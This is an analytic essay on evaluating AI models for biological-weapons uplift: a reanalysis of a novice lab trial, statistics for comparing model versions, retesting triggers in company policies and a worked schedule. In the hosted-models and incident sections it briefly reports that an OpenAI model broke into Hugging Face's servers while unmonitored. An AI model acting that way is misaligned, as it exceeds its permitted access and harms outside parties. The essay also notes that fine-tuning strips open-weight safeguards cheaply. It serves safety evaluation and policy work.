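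*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists several reasons why the result may be too low. The training dataset was small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and the software around the model was simple. OpenAI did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out. It did try taking the most common of several answers to each question, which had helped o1 with cloning questions but did not improve gpt-oss's scores.

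The result could also overstate the practical help the model gives. Some of the training data came from public biology question sets, and training on such questions may improve a model's test scores more than its performance in real work. Most of OpenAI's tests were harmless stand-ins for parts of a biological attack, and none measured what people could do with the fine-tuned model.

The comparison with o3 also carries over any mistake OpenAI made in judging o3, and it is reassuring only if the tests cover the abilities that matter.

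OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because the other models did not have the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on SecureBio's tests, and the same training might have narrowed or closed that gap. Weak fine-tuning, by contrast, makes the absolute risk look too small. OpenAI therefore has better evidence that gpt-oss adds little risk beyond other open-weight models than that it is below the threshold.

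How far a model scores below the threshold also matters. If a developer's best fine-tuned version scores 55% and the threshold is 60%, a modest improvement in methods could push the score over it. A best score of 30% leaves much more room for error. Developers can make the margin easier to judge by publishing scores from before fine-tuning, after removing refusals, and after training for the hazardous skill. They should also show whether scores were still rising when training stopped.

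### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts a model itself can respond to a bad result after release by adding filters, restricting access or withdrawing the version. It can also watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

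*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that monitoring, screening outputs and revoking access all require a deployment that the developer controls, so a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options. In its 2026 study of several open-weight models, RAND found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

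A test of the safeguarded version can support a decision about public access to a hosted model, as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and the weights secure. If the model's weights are open, the same test applies only to people who use the model unmodified, so the evaluation also has to cover versions without refusals, versions with added knowledge and versions with better tools.

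The original files of an open-weight model stay the same, so outside researchers can repeat a test on the same weights years later, which they often can't do with a hosted model. Open models are also useful for defence. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, while accepting that they carry "real and distinct risks".

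Making safeguards harder to remove could reduce the number of modifications developers have to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes weight locking for genome models, which leaves a model's initial behavior unchanged but makes standard fine-tuning less effective at recovering restricted abilities. RAND's Steph Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve tamper-resistant safeguards. Evaluators should treat a claim of resistance as applying only to the methods and amount of training already tested.

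Few developers test open-weight models with later modifications in mind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models, and they propose four practices for open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four practices, and most followed none.

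## Carrying a result over to a newer model

Active Site's laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released stronger models than the ones most participants had used. Whether the trial's finding of no significant uplift applies to a newer model depends on why so few participants succeeded. A better chatbot may change little if they lacked manual skill, but the finding may already be out of date if the problem was bad advice from the chatbots.

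### Where the participants went wrong

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the trial's records. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reconstructed participants' timelines and read their conversations with the models. The team examined one decision in the DNA assembly task: which of 17 pieces to use and how to join them. Participants could make this decision entirely on a computer, success depended on it, and their notebooks recorded their choices.

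Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis classified 56 of those 60 as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 assembled the DNA, so a lack of bench skill appeared to have stopped the other 44. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces, so Rodriguez and colleagues recoded participants by the pieces they used in their last attempt.

| Stage | People who reached it | Lost since the stage before |
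|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Assembled the DNA | 12 | 17 |

By this count, 31 people began their last attempt with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but failed. The success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 29, or 41%. Counting all 56 people as having chosen correctly would put it at 21%. Bench skill still mattered, since most people with a workable plan failed, but it was a smaller obstacle than the original coding suggested.

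The notebooks are better evidence of what participants did than of why they did it. Someone might use the wrong pieces because the model recommended them, because they misread good advice, or because they never asked. The conversations suggest that the models were mainly responsible, as Rodriguez and colleagues found that they frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, had already told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. The counts in the table cover only the AI group, but about 14 of the 76 people without AI also assembled the DNA. Comparing how well the two groups chose pieces would require recoding both in the same way.

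SecureBio had already taken a side on the question. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), published on its site nine days earlier, argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Mak co-wrote both pieces. A sceptic can accept the counts and still discount the interpretation.

The reanalysis also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. It found that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences for participants, and that they recommend the right pieces and method. The older models also did much worse with poorly written prompts.

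The finding about prompts matters because question sets do not contain vague prompts. In an invented example, an older model gives correct advice 70% of the time when the prompt is complete and 30% when it is vague. A newer model does so 90% and 80% of the time. A standard test would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but a novice who writes vague prompts would see a gain of 50. Test scores can therefore understate how much more a new model helps the people an uplift trial studies.

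### What better advice might have changed

If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the number of successes would have been

60 × 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 25

instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, against 18% of the control group. The ratio between the groups would have been about 1.8 instead of 0.85, and the difference just large enough to be significant on the one-sided test that the trial used.

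This is an upper estimate, because the 29 people with a workable plan were not a random selection. They found the right answer despite unreliable advice, so they may have been more careful or persistent than the rest, which would also help them in the lab. If the other 31 would have succeeded half as often, the total would be about 18. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on rate could be as high as 41%. The sample is also small. Twelve successes out of 29 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%, or between 15 and 36 successes among the 60.

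The estimate covers the correction of only one kind of mistake, so a better model could have a larger effect. It might have helped some of the 17 people who never requested materials to get started, or solved problems that came up at the bench. It might also have solved one problem only for people to run into another at a later step. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan this kind of DNA work, leaves similar uncertainty about later steps. Its simulator reports only the first error that blocks a procedure, so the results don't establish whether the rest would have worked.

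The effect on the trial's primary outcome is harder to predict, because participants had to complete all three core tasks. Only 14 people with AI produced the virus, so better advice on DNA assembly could have raised the number who finished from four to 14 at most, just above the 13 that the registered test required. The number would have reached 14 only if DNA assembly was the only core task the other ten had failed.

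A cheaper check is to send the participants' saved messages to a newer model and grade its replies. This uses real novices' prompts, including the bad ones, but it works best for the opening of a conversation, because a participant who got a different answer would have asked something different next. A replay also can't show whether the participant would have followed the new model's advice.

Only a new trial can answer the question, because it would randomly assign people to get better advice instead of observing who happened to find it. The trial would need about 150 people per group, twice as many as the original trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32% on DNA assembly. If the true gain is closer to the lower projection of 18 successes, it would need several times as many.

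### How to compare two versions

Without a new trial, a developer can at least find out whether the new model is more capable than the old one on the same tests. The comparison is fair only if nothing but the model changes.

1. Fix the questions or tasks before seeing either model's answers, and give both models all of them.
2. Run both models again, with the same tools, limits on computation, number of attempts and level of safeguards. Don't copy the older model's score from an earlier report.
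3. Have the same grader score both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Apply one definition of a refusal to both models. Report the scores with refusals counted as wrong, and again on the questions that both models answered.
5. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, then report the average difference with its margin of error.

The subtraction in the last step removes much of the noise, because a hard question tends to be hard for both models. If dᵢ is the newer model's score on question i minus the older model's, then

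- average difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n
- standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If each model answers every question several times, the evaluator averages those runs before subtracting.

Suppose both models answer the same 200 questions. Both are right on 84, only the older model is right on 16, only the newer one is right on 32, and both are wrong on 68. The scores are 50% and 58%, a difference of 8 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question gives a standard error of about 3.4 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. An evaluator who had only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent and would get a 95% interval from about −2 to 18. Because that interval includes zero, the evaluator could not conclude that the newer model had improved.

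Whether an old result carries over depends on this interval and on whether the result was worrying or reassuring. A worrying result carries over if the newer model is at least as capable, which the interval from 1 to 15 points supports. A reassuring result carries over only if the newer model is not meaningfully more capable, and this interval allows a gain of up to 15 points. Even an interval that included zero would not be enough to carry over a reassuring result. The whole interval has to lie below a limit that the evaluator set in advance, as in an equivalence test for a trial.

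Refusals can leave it unclear whether the newer version is better or worse than the older one. In the earlier 200-question example, where the newer version refused 80 questions and the older one 10, the newer version could be anywhere from 16.5 points worse to 28.5 points better. Only a test without refusals would narrow that range much.

An AI grader can also reverse a comparison between two models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that when the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers, its errors only change the size of the difference. When its accuracy differs between the models, the sign can flip. For example, suppose an older model answers 50% of questions correctly and a newer one 48%. The grader accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts 10% of the older model's wrong answers and 20% of the newer model's, which are more fluent. The older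 model then scores 55% and the newer one 58.4%. Adding questions would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain, so people need to check a sample of the grades given to each model's answers.

If the developer has withdrawn the older model, the evaluator can rescore its saved answers with the current grader but cannot repeat the runs with new tools or prompts. Evaluators can partly guard against this by including the same open-weight model in every evaluation. Its weights stay fixed, so a rise in its score from 40% to 45% between two evaluations means the setup has changed.

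*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) reports such a rerun from outside biology. The study measured how often AI-written autobiography invents scenes that the documentary record does not support. Its original texts came from a 2025 model, so it reran the archived prompts for the same 60 days on two 2026 models from different companies. Both failed verification on all 60 days, no better than the 2025 texts. Giving one of the newer models source material to work from did lower its failure rate, to 83.3%.

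Average performance can also improve while the errors that matter most remain. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested one set of models in October 2025 and another in June 2026 on conversations about stroke care. Invented facts fell from 27 to 6 and typing errors from 41 to 4, but the newer models still made three critical mistakes. An equivalent check in biosecurity would list the errors that stopped participants in a trial and compare the two model versions on those errors separately.

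### When test scores can stand in for a trial

A fair comparison shows how much a model's test score has changed. An evaluator can conclude that uplift has changed with it only by treating the score as a surrogate, an easier measure that stands in for uplift.

There is good reason to doubt that a high score translates directly into uplift. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, shortly before Active Site found no significant gain for novices. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. Models working alone correctly identified medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Neither standard medical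 tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure, so evaluators cannot assume that a second model playing a novice is an adequate substitute for real novices.

A surrogate has to change with the real outcome in a way that evaluators can predict, but it does not have to match that outcome exactly. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, studied this problem for companies that want to change an AI product based on tests, without a trial on users. He distinguishes four claims that people might make for a test, which the table applies to biosecurity.

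| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The grader marks answers as experts would | Experts regrade a sample |
| Models | The test ranks models as experts would | Experts compare several models |
| People within a trial | Participants who get better advice succeed more often | Each person's conversations and results |
| Whole trials | Models with better scores give people more uplift | Several trials with different models |

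Developers usually have evidence for the first two claims, but a decision to skip a trial depends on the last. Schultzberg proves that the link within a trial and the link across trials can each hold without the other. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis shows why this matters. In Active Site's trial, choosing the right pieces was essential to success. In another trial with harder bench work, equally good choices might lead to almost no more successes. A model that gave better advice would then score higher without providing much more uplift.

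Biology has far too few trials to test the link between test scores and trial results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* cites only three other public studies of hands-on laboratory work, all tiny or short. Its own trial is the only large one, and its result can't be matched to a single test score because participants could choose among models that changed during the eight weeks. The written studies by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and others add more results, but they used different tasks, participants and baselines.

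A single trial cannot show whether the relationship between score and uplift is stable or peculiar to that trial. A straight line always fits two trials perfectly. With three trials, the correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and with five, 0.878. At SecureBio's estimate of about one large trial a year, five would take about five years. Running one trial with several AI groups, each using a different model, including an old one, would provide more data sooner. The groups would share a laboratory and a control group, which should make each additional result cheaper than a separate trial.

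Even with more trials, noise would hide part of the relationship. Write R² for the share of the variation in true uplift that test scores explain. Schultzberg shows that the R² an analyst observes tends toward

observed R² = κ₁ × κ₂ × true R²

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the reliabilities of the test scores and of the trial results. Each is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the variance of the measurement error. In his example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 make a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24. An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, though the example assumes records of 200 past changes to a product.

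The confidence interval for the primary outcome of Active Site's trial implies a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. If true uplift varied between models with a standard deviation of that size, trials like this one would have a reliability of 0.5, and a true R² of 0.6 between scores and uplift would appear as 0.3 at best. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, differences were easier to detect on single tasks, so those would be a better place to look for a link with scores.

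Even a fairly strong link between test scores and real results would leave most decisions to trials. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support chatbot, test scores explain 60% of the variation in real results. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision, his formulas imply that it could approve about 7% of changes and reject about 3% on test scores alone, and the other 90% would need a trial. When he applied the method to 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, the link was so weak that every change needed a trial.

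The method also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones, which Schultzberg calls his strongest assumption. This assumption may fail in biosecurity if the past trials studied chatbots that answer questions and the new model can also run software, analyse sequences and check its own work. Users of the new model might gain more from each extra point on a test than earlier users did.

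An established link between scores and trial results can also weaken without anyone noticing. If developers run trials only on models with alarming scores, they get no trial evidence about models with reassuring scores. Schultzberg proposes randomly selecting some of the changes that passed on scores alone and running trials on them anyway. For biosecurity, this would mean paying for an occasional human trial of a model that nobody expects to be dangerous.

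### Estimating how long a result lasts

A developer often needs a rough idea of how long a reassuring result will hold before it has any new model to test. If the result rests on a test score below some threshold, then

validity period = (threshold − current score) ÷ yearly gain in score

The yearly gain comes from the scores of successive models, arranged by release date. SecureBio's virology test provides three, all in its multiple-response format.

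| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | April 2026 | 52% |

Scores rose by 17 points in 16 months, or about 13 points a year. If a developer set a hypothetical threshold of 60%, GPT-5.5 would be 8 points below it, which gives a validity period of about seven and a half months at that rate. But the rate varied. At the pace between o1 and o3, 27 points a year, the period would be less than four months, and at the later pace of 8 points a year, it would be one year. A cautious developer would plan around the shortest period.

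The scores all have to be calculated with the same scoring rule. A developer who mixed in the higher virology scores that the Hindustan Times reported would overstate the yearly gain and conclude that a model had already crossed the 60% threshold.

On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, whether there is a gain depends on how refusals are scored. Between GPT-5.2 and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, the refusal-corrected score fell by 3 points, so the formula gives no meaningful period. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score rose by about 3 points.

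The threshold is the weakest part of the calculation. All three models in the table had already passed the expert average of 22%, so if a developer used that average as its limit, the period would have ended before o1. Any higher limit needs a justification. The natural choice would be the score at which people start to get dangerous help, but nobody knows what that score is, because no link between scores and uplift has been established. The formula therefore estimates when a model will reach a chosen score, which may be long before or long after it becomes dangerous.

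The formula also treats progress as gradual, but scores change when a developer releases a model. A margin that should last seven months can disappear in a day if the next release is a large improvement. Saturation also makes the estimated period too long, because it shrinks the yearly gain in scores.

A validity period based on new model releases also doesn't account for changes to the tested model, such as fine-tuning or weaker filters, which can make the result invalid sooner.

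Human trials are harder to complete and publish within periods this short. Active Site published its results about six months after the laboratory work ended, and the reanalysis that explained many of the failures came almost nine months after that. At the pace of improvement between o1 and o3, a reassuring result with an 8-point margin would have stopped applying to new models before the first paper appeared.

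## When to test again

Developers change their models far more often than anyone can repeat a full evaluation, so they need to choose in advance which events will trigger a new test. These triggers should prompt a retest whenever an old result might no longer support a decision, without using up testers' time on changes that don't affect how much the model can help with biology.

### Possible triggers

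| Trigger | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Small updates that add up, better prompting methods, new ways round the safeguards | A large jump soon after the last test |
| Added training compute | Large training runs, even before they finish | Gains from better data, new tools or longer reasoning |
| A jump on a quick test | Gains in the tested skills, whatever the cause | Gains in other skills, or gains hidden by refusals |
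| A new tool or a change to the safeguards | Changes in what users can get from the same weights | Gains from further training |
| Outside evidence, such as an incident or a new trial | Problems the developer's own tests did not anticipate | Misuse that nobody notices or reports |
| A new baseline | Changes in what people can do without the model | Changes in the model itself |

Compute triggers usually rely on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Doubling both increases effective compute fourfold. Effective compute is easy to calculate but has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before.

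A quick test can detect a gain from any source, but only if it has enough questions. Suppose two versions each answer the same 100 questions once, and the standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points. If the developer retests only after a statistically significant gain, it will miss a true gain of 5 points about four times in five.

A safer rule is to repeat the full evaluation unless the quick test rules out a gain of 5 points. With only 100 questions, a gain of up to 9 points would be plausible even if both versions scored the same, so the developer would have to repeat the full evaluation almost every time. To skip it, the developer would have to build a larger quick test or run each question many times.

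An incident can show that a developer has misjudged its model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Biological incidents are likely to be rarer than security breaches and slower to come to light, so a developer that waits for one before retesting may wait too long. Banned accounts and reports of defeated safeguards are more useful triggers for retesting because they come before any harm.

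Companies have tied the baselines for some thresholds to a fixed year. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Better search engines and free models therefore can't bring a model back below these thresholds. A new baseline matters mainly when a developer argues that its model adds little to the risk from other models.

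### Anthropic's policy

Companies themselves set most of the rules on retesting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies address how often to evaluate models.

Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late, and that the results improved because staff had more time to refine their elicitation. Some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering.

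Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, set explicit triggers for retesting. Anthropic would run a comprehensive assessment if a model's performance on automated tests had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. The officer responsible for the policy could also order an assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

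Anthropic dropped those numbers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not quantify "significantly more capable".

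Under the new schedule, a model released the day after the cut-off date for a Risk Report could wait about seven months to appear in the next one, unless Anthropic judges it significantly more capable. The cut-off may be 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months after the first. Readers might still have test results during that time from the system cards Anthropic publishes with new releases, but not the fuller analysis of how capabilities and safeguards combine.

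The old rule was easier to apply consistently, but it could have exempted a model that improved sharply in biology while gaining little elsewhere. Under the new rule, Anthropic can respond to such a case or decide that no response is needed. Outsiders would find that decision hard to dispute without running their own tests.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally. It also covers changes such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features, if they make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable".

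Minor updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) are covered if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This condition is partly circular, because OpenAI can't know whether an update has unexpectedly improved a model's biology capabilities without testing it. A footnote adds that a model derived from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase. The rule works in practice only if OpenAI runs quick tests on the derived models anyway.

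OpenAI runs automated tests on covered models. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is a reason to retest a model when better elicitation methods appear, even if its weights have not changed.

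The same 2025 revision ended OpenAI's distinction between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company now decides only whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical". A model that stays below "High" can therefore improve a great deal without changing category, so readers need its scores as well as its category.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California law and the European code, and described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. In August it announced it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later it was still using the framework to classify its new model, Astra.

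Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is organised around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In the original 2024 version, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) described adding broader risk assessments to its early-warning tests, with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

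The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about them but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed list of triggers. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at points they define in advance, based for example on time, training compute or access to tools. They must also update their risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, a serious incident and doubts about the original tests. If the reason for the update is a change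 that a company makes deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

For their most capable models, signatories must also update the report at least every six months. They can skip this if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. The last exemption requires evidence, such as scores on suitable quick tests that are no higher than the older model's.

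These rules place the burden of proof differently. Under the European exemption, a company has to show that the new model resembles the old one. Under OpenAI's footnote, a derived model inherits its parent's status unless someone has a reason to doubt it. Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group but has to justify the grouping. When the old model's results were reassuring, the European approach is the safest of the three, because a company that lacks evidence of similarity has to test again.

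### Two release decisions

New tools can be a reason to test a model again. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, which combined a web browser, a research tool and the ability to run code. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

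Part of the case for caution was a statement OpenAI made in February 2025, before the agent, that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The new evidence came from biology tests of the agent itself, which reflected what the model could do with its tools. Neither was a trial showing that novices achieved more with the agent, even though OpenAI defines "High" by the help a model gives them.

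OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary status the following month. But it judged that its open-weight model gpt-oss, released two days before GPT-5, did not reach "High" even after fine-tuning for misuse. OpenAI therefore did not extend the precaution to every later release.

In September 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

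Anthropic could base much of the CB-1 finding on earlier evidence. It had already treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, and a worrying result also applies to any model at least as capable. The safeguards could carry over too, because Anthropic has committed in its policy to maintain or improve those it already uses at this level. It would still need to check that they worked on the new model.

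The CB-2 finding was reassuring, so it needed more new evidence. Mythos 5 was already a difficult case, so even a modest improvement over it could matter. Direct comparisons with Mythos 5 on the skills needed to develop novel weapons, with refusals removed, would therefore be much stronger evidence for judging the Opus 5.5 decision than similar scores on general biology.

Anthropic's upper threshold has also changed. Until February 2026, it concerned substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic introduced a threshold for novel weapons that month and revised it in May. So when Anthropic says that an early 2026 model and Opus 5.5 both fell below the upper threshold, it is making two different claims. Mythos 5 is a better comparison for Opus 5.5 because it came out after the May revision.

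### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI applied stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4, because neither company could rule out that its model had a dangerous capability. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat any model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The case for this rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards to legitimate users. The safeguards are worthwhile if

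p × H > C

Suppose six months of safeguards would cost researchers the equivalent of $50 million in lost work and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model is dangerous. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. No human trial of a realistic size could show that the probability is that low, so a developer that waited for measured uplift would usually act too late.

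A developer can loosen safeguards after a reassuring trial, but it can't take back help the model has already given. It also can't recall published weights, so the developer of an open-weight model may have to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk permanently.

Critics object that "cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous or one with a 0.1% chance. Weak tests make this problem worse, because a developer with poor evidence can rule out very little. The restrictions would then depend more on the quality of its tests than on how dangerous its model is.

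Much of the burden of precautionary safeguards falls on legitimate biologists. Vaccine developers and diagnostic laboratories ask about the same pathogens as people planning harm, so a blocked answer could delay their work even if nobody has shown that the model provides uplift. Temporary safeguards can also become permanent, because each new model is usually more capable than the last and the developer may never regain the ability to rule out danger.

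The Active Site trial found no significant uplift among novices, but its results are still consistent with more than a doubling of their success rate, so it does not settle this argument.

Developers can keep the precaution while blocking less legitimate research. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block hazardous requests, so approved researchers can work while anonymous users remain restricted. This helps less if students or small laboratories can't easily get approval. A developer should therefore report how many legitimate requests it blocks and how long approval takes, as well as how many harmful requests it stops.

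A developer should also say what evidence would end the precaution. In cybersecurity, OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level, then ran further evaluations and confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that it had. Biology needs longer deadlines because human trials take months, but a developer can still name the trial, the result that would change its judgement and the date by which it will decide.

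### Who can retest independently

Government institutes are the most obvious independent testers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have staff who can handle sensitive results, and their predecessors tested o1 before release. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab could also retest models. All of these bodies need the developer to tell them when a hosted model changes, give them a version without refusals, and maintain their access to the old model so that they can compare it with the new one under the same conditions.

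Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if a company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. Signatories to the code also agree to use independent evaluators alongside their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

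Outside review under company policies is weaker. OpenAI arranges independent capability tests if it decides that a deployment warrants them and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not properly assess its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the automation of AI research, so even a model that crossed the CB-2 threshold would not trigger a review for its biological capabilities alone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

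These reviewers assess the company's reasoning and evidence, but the policy does not require them to rerun the tests. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures. A law that requires audits could have the same limitation, because an auditor who only checks procedures might confirm that a developer tested on schedule without discovering that its biology test was saturated. To retest a model, an auditor needs a legal right of access and staff who understand biological evaluations.

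### A worked schedule

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a hosted model in February after a full evaluation. Without refusals, the model scores 46% on 400 biology questions and completes 30% of a set of agent tasks. The released version refuses 92% of high-risk requests.

The developer sets its triggers before making any changes. It will investigate further if it cannot rule out a gain of more than 4 points on the questions, or if the success rate on agent tasks rises by more than 10 points. It will not release a version that refuses fewer than 90% of high-risk requests. If a version scores 60% on the questions, the developer will apply stricter safeguards. It will also review the evidence every six months, even if nothing has changed.

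| Month | Event | What the developer tests | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Minor update to the model's tone and formatting | Biology questions and refusals | The capability result, but not the safeguard result |
| June | New tool for running biological software | Agent tasks with the tool, refusals and expert testing | Results for use without the tool |
| August | Six-month review | Old weights with the best current prompts, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the baseline | Whatever the review confirms |
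| November | Full retraining | Everything | Worrying results, until new evidence overturns them |

In April, the developer runs both versions ten times on every question and averages the runs. The update scores 1 point higher, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 24 points across the 400 questions. The standard error is 24 ÷ √400, or 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points. This rules out a gain of more than 4 points, so the February capability result still applies.

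However, the update refuses only 84% of high-risk requests. The developer adds a stricter filter, which raises the rate to 93%, and checks that the filter does not block ordinary biology. The developer will also compare later updates with the February version instead of each one's predecessor. Otherwise, five updates could add 1 point each, 5 in total, without setting off the trigger.

In June, the model's weights stay the same, so the original question set detects no change. With the new tool, the model completes 52% of the agent tasks, up 22 percentage points. The developer limits the tool to approved researchers and commissions a planning study comparing novices who use the model with the tool to novices who use it without.

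In August, better prompts raise the February weights' score from 46% to 51%. The weights are the same, so the first evaluation underestimated the model. The margin below the 60% limit has shrunk from 14 points to 9, so the developer moves its next review forward to October. It also updates the baseline for the planning study because the leading search engine has added a more capable AI assistant.

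By November, the developer has trained a new model with three times the computing power and methods twice as efficient, a sixfold increase in effective compute. The developer reuses its questions and software but does not carry over any reassuring results from earlier tests. The new model scores 58%. Allowing for the choice of questions, its average score across similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 63%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the limit.

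It releases the model with the stricter safeguards and starts a human trial that will report in May. Before the trial begins, it publishes the largest uplift it would accept and agrees to loosen the safeguards only if the whole confidence interval falls below that figure. It also keeps the November version available to testers, because by May most customers will probably be using a later one.
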